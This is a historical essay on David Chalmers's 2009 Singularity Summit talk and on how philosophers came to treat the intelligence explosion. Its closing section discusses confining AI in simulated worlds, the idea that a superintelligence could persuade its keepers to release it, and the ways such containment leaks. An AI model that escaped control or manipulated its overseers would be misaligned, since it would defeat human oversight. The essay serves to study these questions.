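# David Chalmers's 2009 Singularity Summit talk and how analytic philosophers took up the singularity

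## The singularity idea and the Singularity Summits before 2009

The technological singularity, also called the intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent than themselves, and so on, until they far surpass human ability. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and until 2009 it was discussed mostly outside universities, by science-fiction writers, futurists and programmers. In October of that year David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk about it at the Singularity Summit in New York. He developed the talk into *The Singularity* (2010), an article of nearly sixty pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and in 2012 the journal devoted two issues to commentaries on it.

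### Good's intelligence explosion

Chalmers took up an argument made by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1960 IBM asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early machine that used a network of artificial neurons to learn to recognise simple visual patterns. According to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, this work on neural networks prompted Good to write about where such machines might lead.

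In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

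Chalmers spells out a step in the passage that is easy to miss. If people build a machine more intelligent than any person, it will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Because people designed the first machine, it is at most as intelligent as the best they could design. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successors, so if every machine does what it is able to do, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. The argument does not establish how large each step is, and the sequence would level off if the gains shrank fast enough.

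Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry."

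People who quote Good's sentence about the last invention usually leave out its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves it out too. Good's article, written during the Cold War, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

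### The speed explosion

Good's argument is about how intelligent machines become, while a separate argument concerns how fast they run. For decades, human engineers doubled computing speed at regular intervals. If machines did that work instead, each doubling would also speed up the designers, so the next would come sooner.

The neatest version is from 1996 and belongs to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-described Singularitarian, meaning someone who expects a singularity and works to bring it about or make it go well. Say that a doubling takes two years of work, as the designers themselves experience time. Two years after machines reach human level, their speed doubles. The next two years of work now take them one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on:

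2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The infinite series sums to four years. After *n* doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. After ten, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as they did at the start, and the four-year limit is less than a day and a half away.

The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. He suggested on the extropians mailing list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in the same thread that extra intelligence was unnecessary, because doubling speed every two subjective years was enough to outpace the difficulty of any task, however it grew. That reply assumes the point at issue, since designing faster chips may also get harder. If each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before, the gain in speed would only offset the extra work, and speed would double every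 two calendar years forever. Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

The speed explosion had appeared in print eleven years earlier, in a less tidy form. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed a series of milestones for the field, among them a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in areas such as mathematics and computer science. Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on the theory of inductive inference, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of progress depended on the number of computer scientists. His model has two equations:

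dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here *c* is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is yearly spending on machine researchers. The constant *A*, about 0.173, gives the old four-year doubling as long as *c* stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Growth in proportion to size has a constant doubling time, but when growth is in proportion to the square of size, each doubling takes about half as long as the last, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, much as in Yudkowsky's sum.

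In Solomonoff's model, the time to the "infinity point" depends on how much is spent on machines. If a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), the point is 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth 21.51. He guessed that in forty years the equivalent of ten thousand human brains would cost 100 million dollars, so that spending ten million a year would reach the point about eleven years later, around 2036 counting from 1985. He did not believe in a literal infinity, writing that such results usually mean the equations break down. He estimated instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his model the number of machine researchers grows, whereas in Yudkowsky's calculation the same researchers think faster.

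More speed need not mean more intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Chalmers also treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, though he notes that they combine well. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and ten per cent more intelligent, and nothing got in the way, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Physical limits prevent this, but he thinks machines could still go far beyond human beings, since human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

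### The word and its senses

Good never used the word "singularity". Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, first applied it to smarter-than-human machines on a panel in 1982, then used it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The *Omni* passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole, past which nobody can see. Vinge was partly complaining as a writer that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a hundred years ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

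Ten years later Vinge wrote the essay that spread the term, for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge quoted Good, including the condition about docility, but thought Good had not pursued the disturbing implication that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. As a precursor, he cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, although von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress.

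The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He used long-run trends in technology to forecast that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for human.

By this time the word "singularity" referred to several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three of them, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

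- **Accelerating change**, Kurzweil's school. Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past suggests. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so that one can date future inventions fairly precisely.
- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school. Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than gadgets alone could. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what follows, because predicting a superior mind's moves takes a mind at least as good.
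- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event horizon claim that no one can foresee what happens after that point. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over the work. Yudkowsky objected to people who mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

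Chalmers cites this taxonomy but sorts the uses a little differently. In a loose sense, the word means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses the word only in what he calls the core sense, which lies between these two and means an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion and with or without infinities. This gives Vinge's word Good's meaning, although Yudkowsky points out that the original meaning was the event horizon. The core sense is easier to argue for or against than the claim that everything will become unpredictable, because critics can reject particular steps in Good's mechanism.

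### The Singularity Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces the mission from the Institute's tax forms up to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" meant that the machine would be good for human beings.

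The Institute's aims of hastening the Singularity and making it safe seemed to conflict, and outsiders noticed. In April 2006 Kip Werking commented on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!. He quoted the Institute's pledge on its website "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and asked why people who expected a probable disaster wanted it sooner. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He wrote that the Institute intended to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and, if it was, to build it. He admitted that he was not confident an intelligence explosion would turn out well. By July 2009 the Institute was describing itself as a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies, in a press release preserved as the Lifeboat Foundation's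 *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009 in New York* (2009).

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists the Summits' founders as the Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal. Thiel was already an adviser and patron of the Institute in 2006, and Forbes (2009) reported that he had given it more than $100,000 by October 2009.

At the time, however, Emerson told the blog that the first Summit was a Stanford event and that the Institute was only a co-sponsor. A press release that Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* supports his account. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about the relations between people and computers, hosted the event. The other sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website, a biotechnology company and a student group of transhumanists,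 people who want to use technology to expand human capacities. The Summits therefore began with a respectable academic host, three years before Chalmers spoke at one.

The summit on 13 May 2006 was free to attend and took place in a hall with about 1,800 seats. Kurzweil gave the keynote. Yudkowsky spoke about the human importance of the intelligence explosion, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter spoke about his attempt to "muse rationally" on the scenario. The speakers also included sceptics, among them the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who gave a talk called "Being good enough" by video link from Maine.

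In September 2007 the Institute held the 2007 Singularity Summit over two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that the organisers had kept the ticket price to $50 to attract a large audience and raise awareness. About 600 people came, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Yudkowsky presented his three schools there. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told the audience to think of the singularity as "a period, not an event", a gradual spread of computing through human life, which leaves little room for an explosion. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, by contrast, said a positive singularity could come in nine years, "If We Really, Really Try". At the 2008 Summit, also in the San Francisco Bay Area, Vinge took part in a conversation,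 Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan, and people from Intel and IBM spoke.

### Chalmers and analytic philosophy

Few philosophers spoke at these meetings. The 2006 press release described only one speaker, Nick Bostrom, as a philosopher, and most speakers in 2007 and 2008 were engineers, entrepreneurs and futurists.

Chalmers works in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in philosophy departments in the English-speaking world. It grew out of the work of logicians such as Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, and its methods are still close to logic. Analytic philosophers define their terms, set out an argument as premises and a conclusion, and look for a premise that fails, often using an imaginary case. Chalmers thought this method suited a speculative subject especially well, because a formal argument shows "just what opponents need to deny" and lets everyone judge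 the consequences of denying it.

Chalmers made his reputation with the "hard problem" of consciousness, which he named in the 1990s. Science can hope to explain how a brain tells colours apart, directs attention or reports on its own states. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience, such as why seeing red feels like something. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that a complete physical description of the brain would leave that question open. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal's symposium, guest editor Awret (2012) calls this a "further fact" view of consciousness.

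Despite that view, Chalmers thinks a computer could have a mind. He holds that, in our world, a system that reproduced the brain's inner computational structure would also reproduce the important aspects of its mental life. In 2009 he directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University, and he had been interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion since he was a student.

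## What philosophers had said before 2009

In the decades before Chalmers spoke in New York, philosophers debating machine minds nearly always asked whether machines could have minds at all. Turing framed the debate in 1950, when he proposed in the philosophy journal *Mind* to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test of conversation. In a talk a year later, he predicted that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Philosophers hardly discussed this prediction, though they wrote a great deal about the 1950 paper.

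### Whether a machine could think

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that the mind is not a computer, using a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a sentence that it cannot prove, but that people who understand the system can see to be true. Lucas reasoned that a computer is a formal system in physical form, so for every computer there is a truth that a human mind can see and the computer cannot produce. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in the 1990s and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

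In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at Berkeley, criticized the AI researchers of the time for assuming that intelligence consists of applying explicit rules to symbols. He argued that skilled people, such as good drivers and chess players, mostly see what a situation calls for instead of applying rules, and that no list of rules would capture this ability.

Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus in his 2010 article that an intelligence explosion does not require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanism, but not an algorithmic one. Dreyfus allows that it may be a mechanism that works without symbols, as artificial neural networks do. If either is right, engineers could in principle build something that works the same way. The reply fits Lucas less well, because he meant to refute mechanism altogether.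 But Lucas allowed in the same paper that somebody might one day build a system of valves and relays so complicated that it had a mind, which is all Chalmers needs, although Lucas said it would no longer count as a machine.

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his example, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the man still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and picks its replies from the store. Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster, however well it talked.

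Chalmers sets aside Searle's and Block's arguments by stipulating, for the purposes of the argument, that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. Machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. One odd result is that Block's talking machine counts as intelligent, but this does little harm because nobody could build it. Even a short conversation can go in more ways than any machine could store.

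Chalmers notes one remaining objection, that the brain is not a mechanism. If a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, as Descartes held, a copy of the brain might leave out whatever makes people intelligent. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form. Even if consciousness affects behaviour, he sees little reason to think its role would be impossible to emulate. He does not regard the matter as settled.

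### Searle and Kurzweil in 1999

Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle and Block were all asking what a machine could be. In these works, they did not consider what would happen if machines outperformed people at everything, including designing machines. Searle came close to that question in 1999 but passed over it.

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that computers would soon exceed people in intelligence and that people would copy their minds onto computers. Reviewing it for The New York Review of Books that April, Searle supposed for the sake of argument that we would soon have computers more "intelligent" than we are, and asked "Then what?" He went straight on to uploading, asking whether the copy would be conscious and who would own his house if he made a million copies of himself.

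Searle's main complaint was that Kurzweil confused simulating a process with duplicating it. He argued that since nobody thinks a perfect computer simulation of the stomach could digest a pizza, nobody should think a simulated brain is conscious. He made a similar argument about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second but, according to Searle, had no way of knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces. He held that it had no intelligence in the psychological sense. But he thought it was "perfectly legitimate" to call the machine more intelligent in another sense, which he called "observer-relative", because it produced better results.

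Searle's review of Kurzweil conceded more than he made it sound. He granted Kurzweil's claims about computing power but called them irrelevant to "the issues that really concern us about human consciousness and cognition". By intelligence, Chalmers means only the ability to produce better results, so a reader could accept everything in the review and still expect an intelligence explosion. Even if Kurzweil's claims are irrelevant to consciousness and cognition, a machine that was better than people at designing machines or weapons would concern most of us, whether or not it was conscious.

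In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May, Kurzweil argued that the man in the Chinese room is only the central processor and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He wrote that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, and that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza. Searle answered that "functionally equivalent" only hides the difference between simulation and duplication. His pocket calculator, he argued, is functionally equivalent to him at producing sums but has none of the conscious thoughts he has when adding. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, provided that it shared the brain's power to cause consciousness, but he argued that shuffling symbols would not guarantee that power.

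Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had written a similar book, also sent the editors a reply. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, Moravec (1999) saw the review as a sign of a chasm between the intuitions of Western philosophy of mind and the findings of the new sciences of mind.

Other philosophers reviewed Kurzweil's book the same year. Colin McGinn, in *Hello, HAL* (*New York Times*, 1999), ranked it the best of three books about AI. He was sceptical about machine consciousness, but Hofstadter later complained that McGinn had accepted the extraordinary technical claims at face value. Diane Proudfoot wrote in *Science* that Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy gave her "little confidence in his imaginings about the future" (quoted in The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*). So philosophers had already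 discussed the prediction in widely read publications.

The debate then turned further towards the soul. The Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design, collected the participants' arguments in a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*. Angelica (2001), in *Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*, previewed a long reply to Searle in which Kurzweil claimed that the Chinese room argument, applied to the human brain, would show that brains understand nothing either. Another contributor, William Dembski, had adapted his essay from an attack on materialist accounts of the mind in the magazine *First Things*. Dembski, in *The Primacy of the First Person*, noted that most of the magazine's readers would have agreed with him.

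### The exceptions

In a footnote, Chalmers lists four academics who had already discussed the singularity: the philosopher Bostrom, and Hanson, Moravec and Hofstadter, who worked in other fields.

Nick Bostrom was a doctoral student at the London School of Economics when he published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated the human brain's processing power and when computers would match it, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The organisers of the 2006 Summit used almost the same words in their programme, which an attendee reproduced in the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006).

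In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence need not have human motives, so everything could depend on the goals its makers gave it at the start. A superintelligence whose overriding goal was to make paperclips might turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example does not depend on whether the machine is conscious, so Searle's objection does not apply to it.

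Nick Bostrom was no outsider among the singularity's advocates. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by the time of the first Summit he directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about the human future, including the risks of extinction. *The Singularity Summit* (nemorathwald 2006), an excited blog post, used a term from science-fiction conventions when it included him in "the most exciting lineup of Guests of Honor ever".

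Robin Hanson, the economist who had doubted Yudkowsky's speed calculation in 1996, published *Economics of the Singularity* in 2008. He argued that world economic growth had sped up abruptly with farming and again with industry, and that intelligent machines could cause a third jump, after which the economy might double in weeks. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998), Moravec forecast that robots would match and then surpass people in the twenty-first century, and he welcomed them as humanity's offspring.

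Chalmers might have added John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie surveyed the ways humanity might die out, including being replaced by intelligent machines. He treated this as one danger among many, alongside nuclear war and disease, and did not develop Good's argument.

### Hofstadter's symposia

Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tried to get the subject discussed in universities several years before the first Summit. His earlier events had been about what programs could create, such as one on computer-composed music at Stanford in November 1997. Stanford's announcement listed the philosopher Daniel Dennett as a participant. In 1999 Hofstadter organised a symposium at Indiana University on the prospect of superintelligent machines, and on 1 April 2000 he held another at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace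 Humanity by 2100?"

In 2000, Hofstadter moderated a panel of two roboticists and inventors (Moravec and Kurzweil), three computer scientists, a nanotechnologist, a radio astronomer and an editor of *Wired*. Stanford's philosophy department was one of the sponsors, but no philosopher was on stage. In the announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list as *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, Hofstadter explained that he was holding the event because Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were "not the works of crackpots", even though they read like science fiction. He asked whether our children or grandchildren would be the last generation to experience the human condition.

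Between 700 and 800 people came, according to an attendee's account, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000). Hofstadter told them he had deliberately invited nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he did not want another debate about whether machines could be conscious. He wanted to know how people should deal with such machines.

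After setting aside Searle's question, the panel argued about danger. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had just published an essay in *Wired* warning that self-reproducing technologies could escape human control. Moravec answered him in a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He said the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and any company that improves a process even slightly grows at the expense of its rivals. He expected defences to evolve as immune systems had. A computer that carried out a billion instructions a second was then about equal to a guppy, and Moravec thought robots would pass through the levels of the lizard and the mouse and reach reasoning within thirty or forty years.

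Joy fared worse with the audience. He asked the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle dodged the question. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development in case it harmed the world. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that some caution was probably wise. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years". The institute promotes nanotechnology and Merkle was affiliated with it, so it was not neutral. Hofstadter told the attendee afterwards that he had heard nothing new.

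Hofstadter was still dissatisfied when he spoke at the 2006 Summit, second on the programme after Kurzweil. He said the singularity idea raised "a gigantic, swirling cloud of profound and vital questions", as Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the Wildcard of Advanced Software* quotes him. He doubted the short timescales and the talk of immortality, according to a blogger's summary, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*. He also worried that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor produced serious arguments against them. *Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account, describes his best point as the need for much more rigorous discussion of the subject. He later gave up his doubts about the pace of AI, as the post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* recounts from a 2023 interview.

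### Had academics neglected the subject?

Chalmers made the same complaint in 2010, writing that one might expect the singularity to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but that in practice it had not. Good's article had found few admirers at the time, and later discussion had mostly taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers was still making the complaint two years later. *Philosopher David Chalmers* (Danaylov 2012), a summary of an interview with him, lists among its topics the failure of academia, and of philosophy in particular, to engage with technology.

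The claim is somewhat too strong for academia as a whole, as Chalmers's other footnotes show. He cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" (2003), programs that would rewrite their own code once they had proved that the change was an improvement, and Shane Legg, who wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008. Solomonoff's 1985 model had appeared in an academic journal. Other academics thought about the subject without publishing on it formally. *What about the Singularity?* (2006), a computer scientist's note on the University of Michigan's engineering website, imagined a machine that might destroy humanity by accident while learning something else. He wrote that people in 2050 would perhaps laugh at the worry, as we laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, "but perhaps not."

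These people worked mostly alone, in different fields, and did not answer one another in print, so their work did not yet amount to an academic debate.

The claim that academics neglected the singularity holds up much better for philosophers. Chalmers lists only one, Bostrom, and Leslie is a second. Chalmers suggests that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" put academics off. That may be true of scientists, but it can hardly be the main reason for philosophers, who often speculate. The man in Searle's Chinese room would need millions of years to answer a question, as Kurzweil pointed out, and Chalmers himself is well known for an argument about zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without experiences. The 1999 reviews suggest instead that philosophers of mind cared most about consciousness and understanding, and that those who thought computers could have neither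 saw little left to discuss.

### Chalmers before 2009

Chalmers thought that computers could have minds, so he had no such reason to stop. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, he traces his interest in the singularity to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana. He writes that, like many people, he had "the phenomenology of having thought up the idea myself", but that others had probably influenced him, since he had certainly come across *Mind Children*, in which Moravec discusses it.

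Around 1990, Chalmers worked on topics related to the singularity but not on the singularity itself. For a 1990 paper, *The Evolution of Learning*, he simulated natural selection on the rules by which simple neural networks learn. One of the rules that evolved was a standard one that engineers had designed decades earlier. A year later he published a paper on Searle's Chinese room.

In 1996 Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, with the journalist Maxine McKew as host. He recalls that he argued for the idea "vigorously". The other guests were the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Doug Lenat. Lenat was then leading an attempt to type common-sense knowledge into a computer, one fact at a time. Brooks was evidently not persuaded, or not permanently, since he told the 2007 Summit to expect the singularity to be a period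 and not an event.

Chalmers first encountered the word "singularity" in 1997 on Yudkowsky's website, along with the idea that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion might happen together. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point fascinated him. He took this convergence to be the essence of the singularity, and he admits he was somewhat disappointed that later writers dropped it.

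Chalmers says he always considered the subject important, both practically and philosophically. But the site map of his website, which lists his papers on AI and computation back to 1990, has no title about superintelligence or the singularity before 2010. He had been thinking about the idea for most of twenty years, but wrote about it only after he was invited to the Summit.

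## The October 2009 talk and its road to a journal

The Singularity Institute held its fourth Summit on 3 and 4 October 2009 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, said that moving the event from California would open it to the East Coast and Europe. He added in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009 in New York* (2009), an announcement on Kurzweil's website, that the programme would now include "deeper philosophical issues of consciousness such as mind uploading".

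### The invitation

Chalmers was the obvious philosopher to ask about consciousness, and he was also nearby, having begun a visiting professorship at New York University that year, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. In a press release of 17 July, which the Lifeboat Foundation preserved, the Institute named him in the headline beside Kurzweil and said he would discuss uploading.

The Institute's supporters invited Chalmers despite disagreeing with him. In August Yudkowsky advertised the Summit on Less Wrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, and wrote that the organisers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level this year". Under his post, *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), one reader asked whether this was the Chalmers of the zombie argument, and others joked about bringing garlic. Most of the forum's regulars thought that argument badly wrong. One commenter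 nevertheless called him probably one of the greatest philosophers of the time, "even if he is insane". Someone else replied that a person who gets nine steps of an argument right and goes mad at the tenth is far more interesting to read than one who goes wrong at step two. Another commenter, arguing against spending effort on a webcast, said that the Summits existed mainly to get clever outsiders to listen. Chalmers was such an outsider, and his fame could attract others.

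Chalmers credits the invitation with prompting him to think further about the singularity. His talk, "Simulation and the Singularity", differed slightly from the one the Institute had announced. He spent much of it on whether machines would become superintelligent and how people could control them, and discussed uploading near the end.

### The Summit

More than 800 people attended the summit. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, Myers (2009) gave the price of a weekend ticket as $498, about ten times what the Institute had charged in 2007. Over lunch she met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the singularity was vital to their long-term investments. She also phoned a sceptic, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science, who said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

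The summit had more than thirty talks and panels over two days. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute (now MIRI), opened with four claims: intelligence can transform the world, an intelligence explosion may be sudden, an uncontrolled one would kill us, and a controlled one could save us. Anders Sandberg, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, described how engineers might scan a brain and run a copy of it on a computer. He said he did not know whether the copy would have a mind, and that he wanted to test it. The engineer Itamar Arel thought that human-level AI might be possible in about ten years. When he asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed, according to *Singularity Summit 2009*, a talk-by-talk review by the science blogger Razib Khan.

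Other speakers covered quantum computing, DNA as a building material, and driverless cars. The investor Peter Thiel asked people to vote on which of seven disasters worried them most. According to press excerpts on the web page *Singularity Summit 2009*, the list included a war fought with hydrogen bombs, a plague made by terrorists, and the singularity taking too long to arrive.

Ari Schulman covered the event for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of using technology to remake human beings. He compared Kurzweil, who closed the first day and overran by twenty minutes, to a king coming down after a play to give judgment. Much of the rest bored him, and he complained that many speakers had just added a few words about the singularity to the start and end of a talk they had given elsewhere. Chalmers, who spoke late that first afternoon, had written his talk about the singularity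 itself.

### "Simulation and the Singularity"

Chalmers began with Good's passage about the ultraintelligent machine and spent several slides analyzing its argument. He used "AI" for machines of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines above that level and "AI++" for machines far above it. The three premises were that there will be AI, that once there is AI there will be AI+, and that once there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise held only "absent defeaters", meaning as long as nothing stopped people or machines from using their abilities to build such systems.

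Chalmers expected the singularity later than most people on the programme, including Kurzweil. An attendee wrote in the blog post *David Chalmers* (2009) that Chalmers expected it to take centuries, not decades. When Chalmers repeated the talk in New York a few weeks later, he suggested that AI might come within 3,000 years and that people who expected it within fifty were a bit too optimistic, according to *The Singularity and Simulation*, a post by the philosopher Richard Brown, who was in the audience.

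Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reported Chalmers's comparison of four ways to build AI. Chalmers called writing the program directly "really hard" and machine learning "still hard". He thought copying a brain might work but was not extendible, meaning it could not easily be improved to produce something smarter. A better scanner would make a more faithful copy, but even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. He favored simulated evolution, which was "where my money is". Programmers would put simple programs into a virtual environment, keep the ones that did best, let them vary, and repeat.

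The case for using evolution to create AI is that a blind process with no understanding of intelligence has already produced human beings, so a similar process with some human guidance ought to be able to produce intelligence again. Nobody would need to design a mind, so this approach also avoids the objection that minds are too complicated for us to design. But natural evolution took billions of years and a whole planet, so we can infer little from its success about how long we would need.

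Simulated evolution also appealed to Chalmers because of its safety. If AI grew up inside a virtual world, people could keep it there. He called this a "leakproof singularity", and his rules for it were to create AI only in simulated worlds, give it no external input, go slow, and allow "no red pills". The last rule is a joke about *The Matrix*, whose hero swallows a red pill and discovers that his world is a computer simulation. (Chalmers had written an essay about the film's philosophy for its official website in 2003.) The most important thing, as Wood quotes him, was "preventing information from leaking in". People would watch the simulated beings, but the beings must not find out how people reacted to them, because a superintelligence that knew enough about its keepers could work out how to talk them into releasing it.

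Chalmers wanted to confine the simulated creatures and also breed them for good character. Stuart Fox, in Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), reported that the programmers could make the simulated world favour traits friendly to human beings and drive hostile ones to extinction. Salamon had proposed that morning that designers give a machine the right goals at the start. She stressed that this is not the same as caging it, because the machine would pursue those goals with all its intelligence.

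Selection also sends information into the simulated world, a difficulty none of the reports mentions. If beings with some trait keep dying out, a clever enough survivor could infer that somebody dislikes the trait, and perhaps guess what that somebody is like. The rule about going slow is also hard to combine with evolution, which would be practical only if the simulated world ran enormously faster than ours, and the faster it runs, the less time the people outside have to notice that anything has gone wrong.

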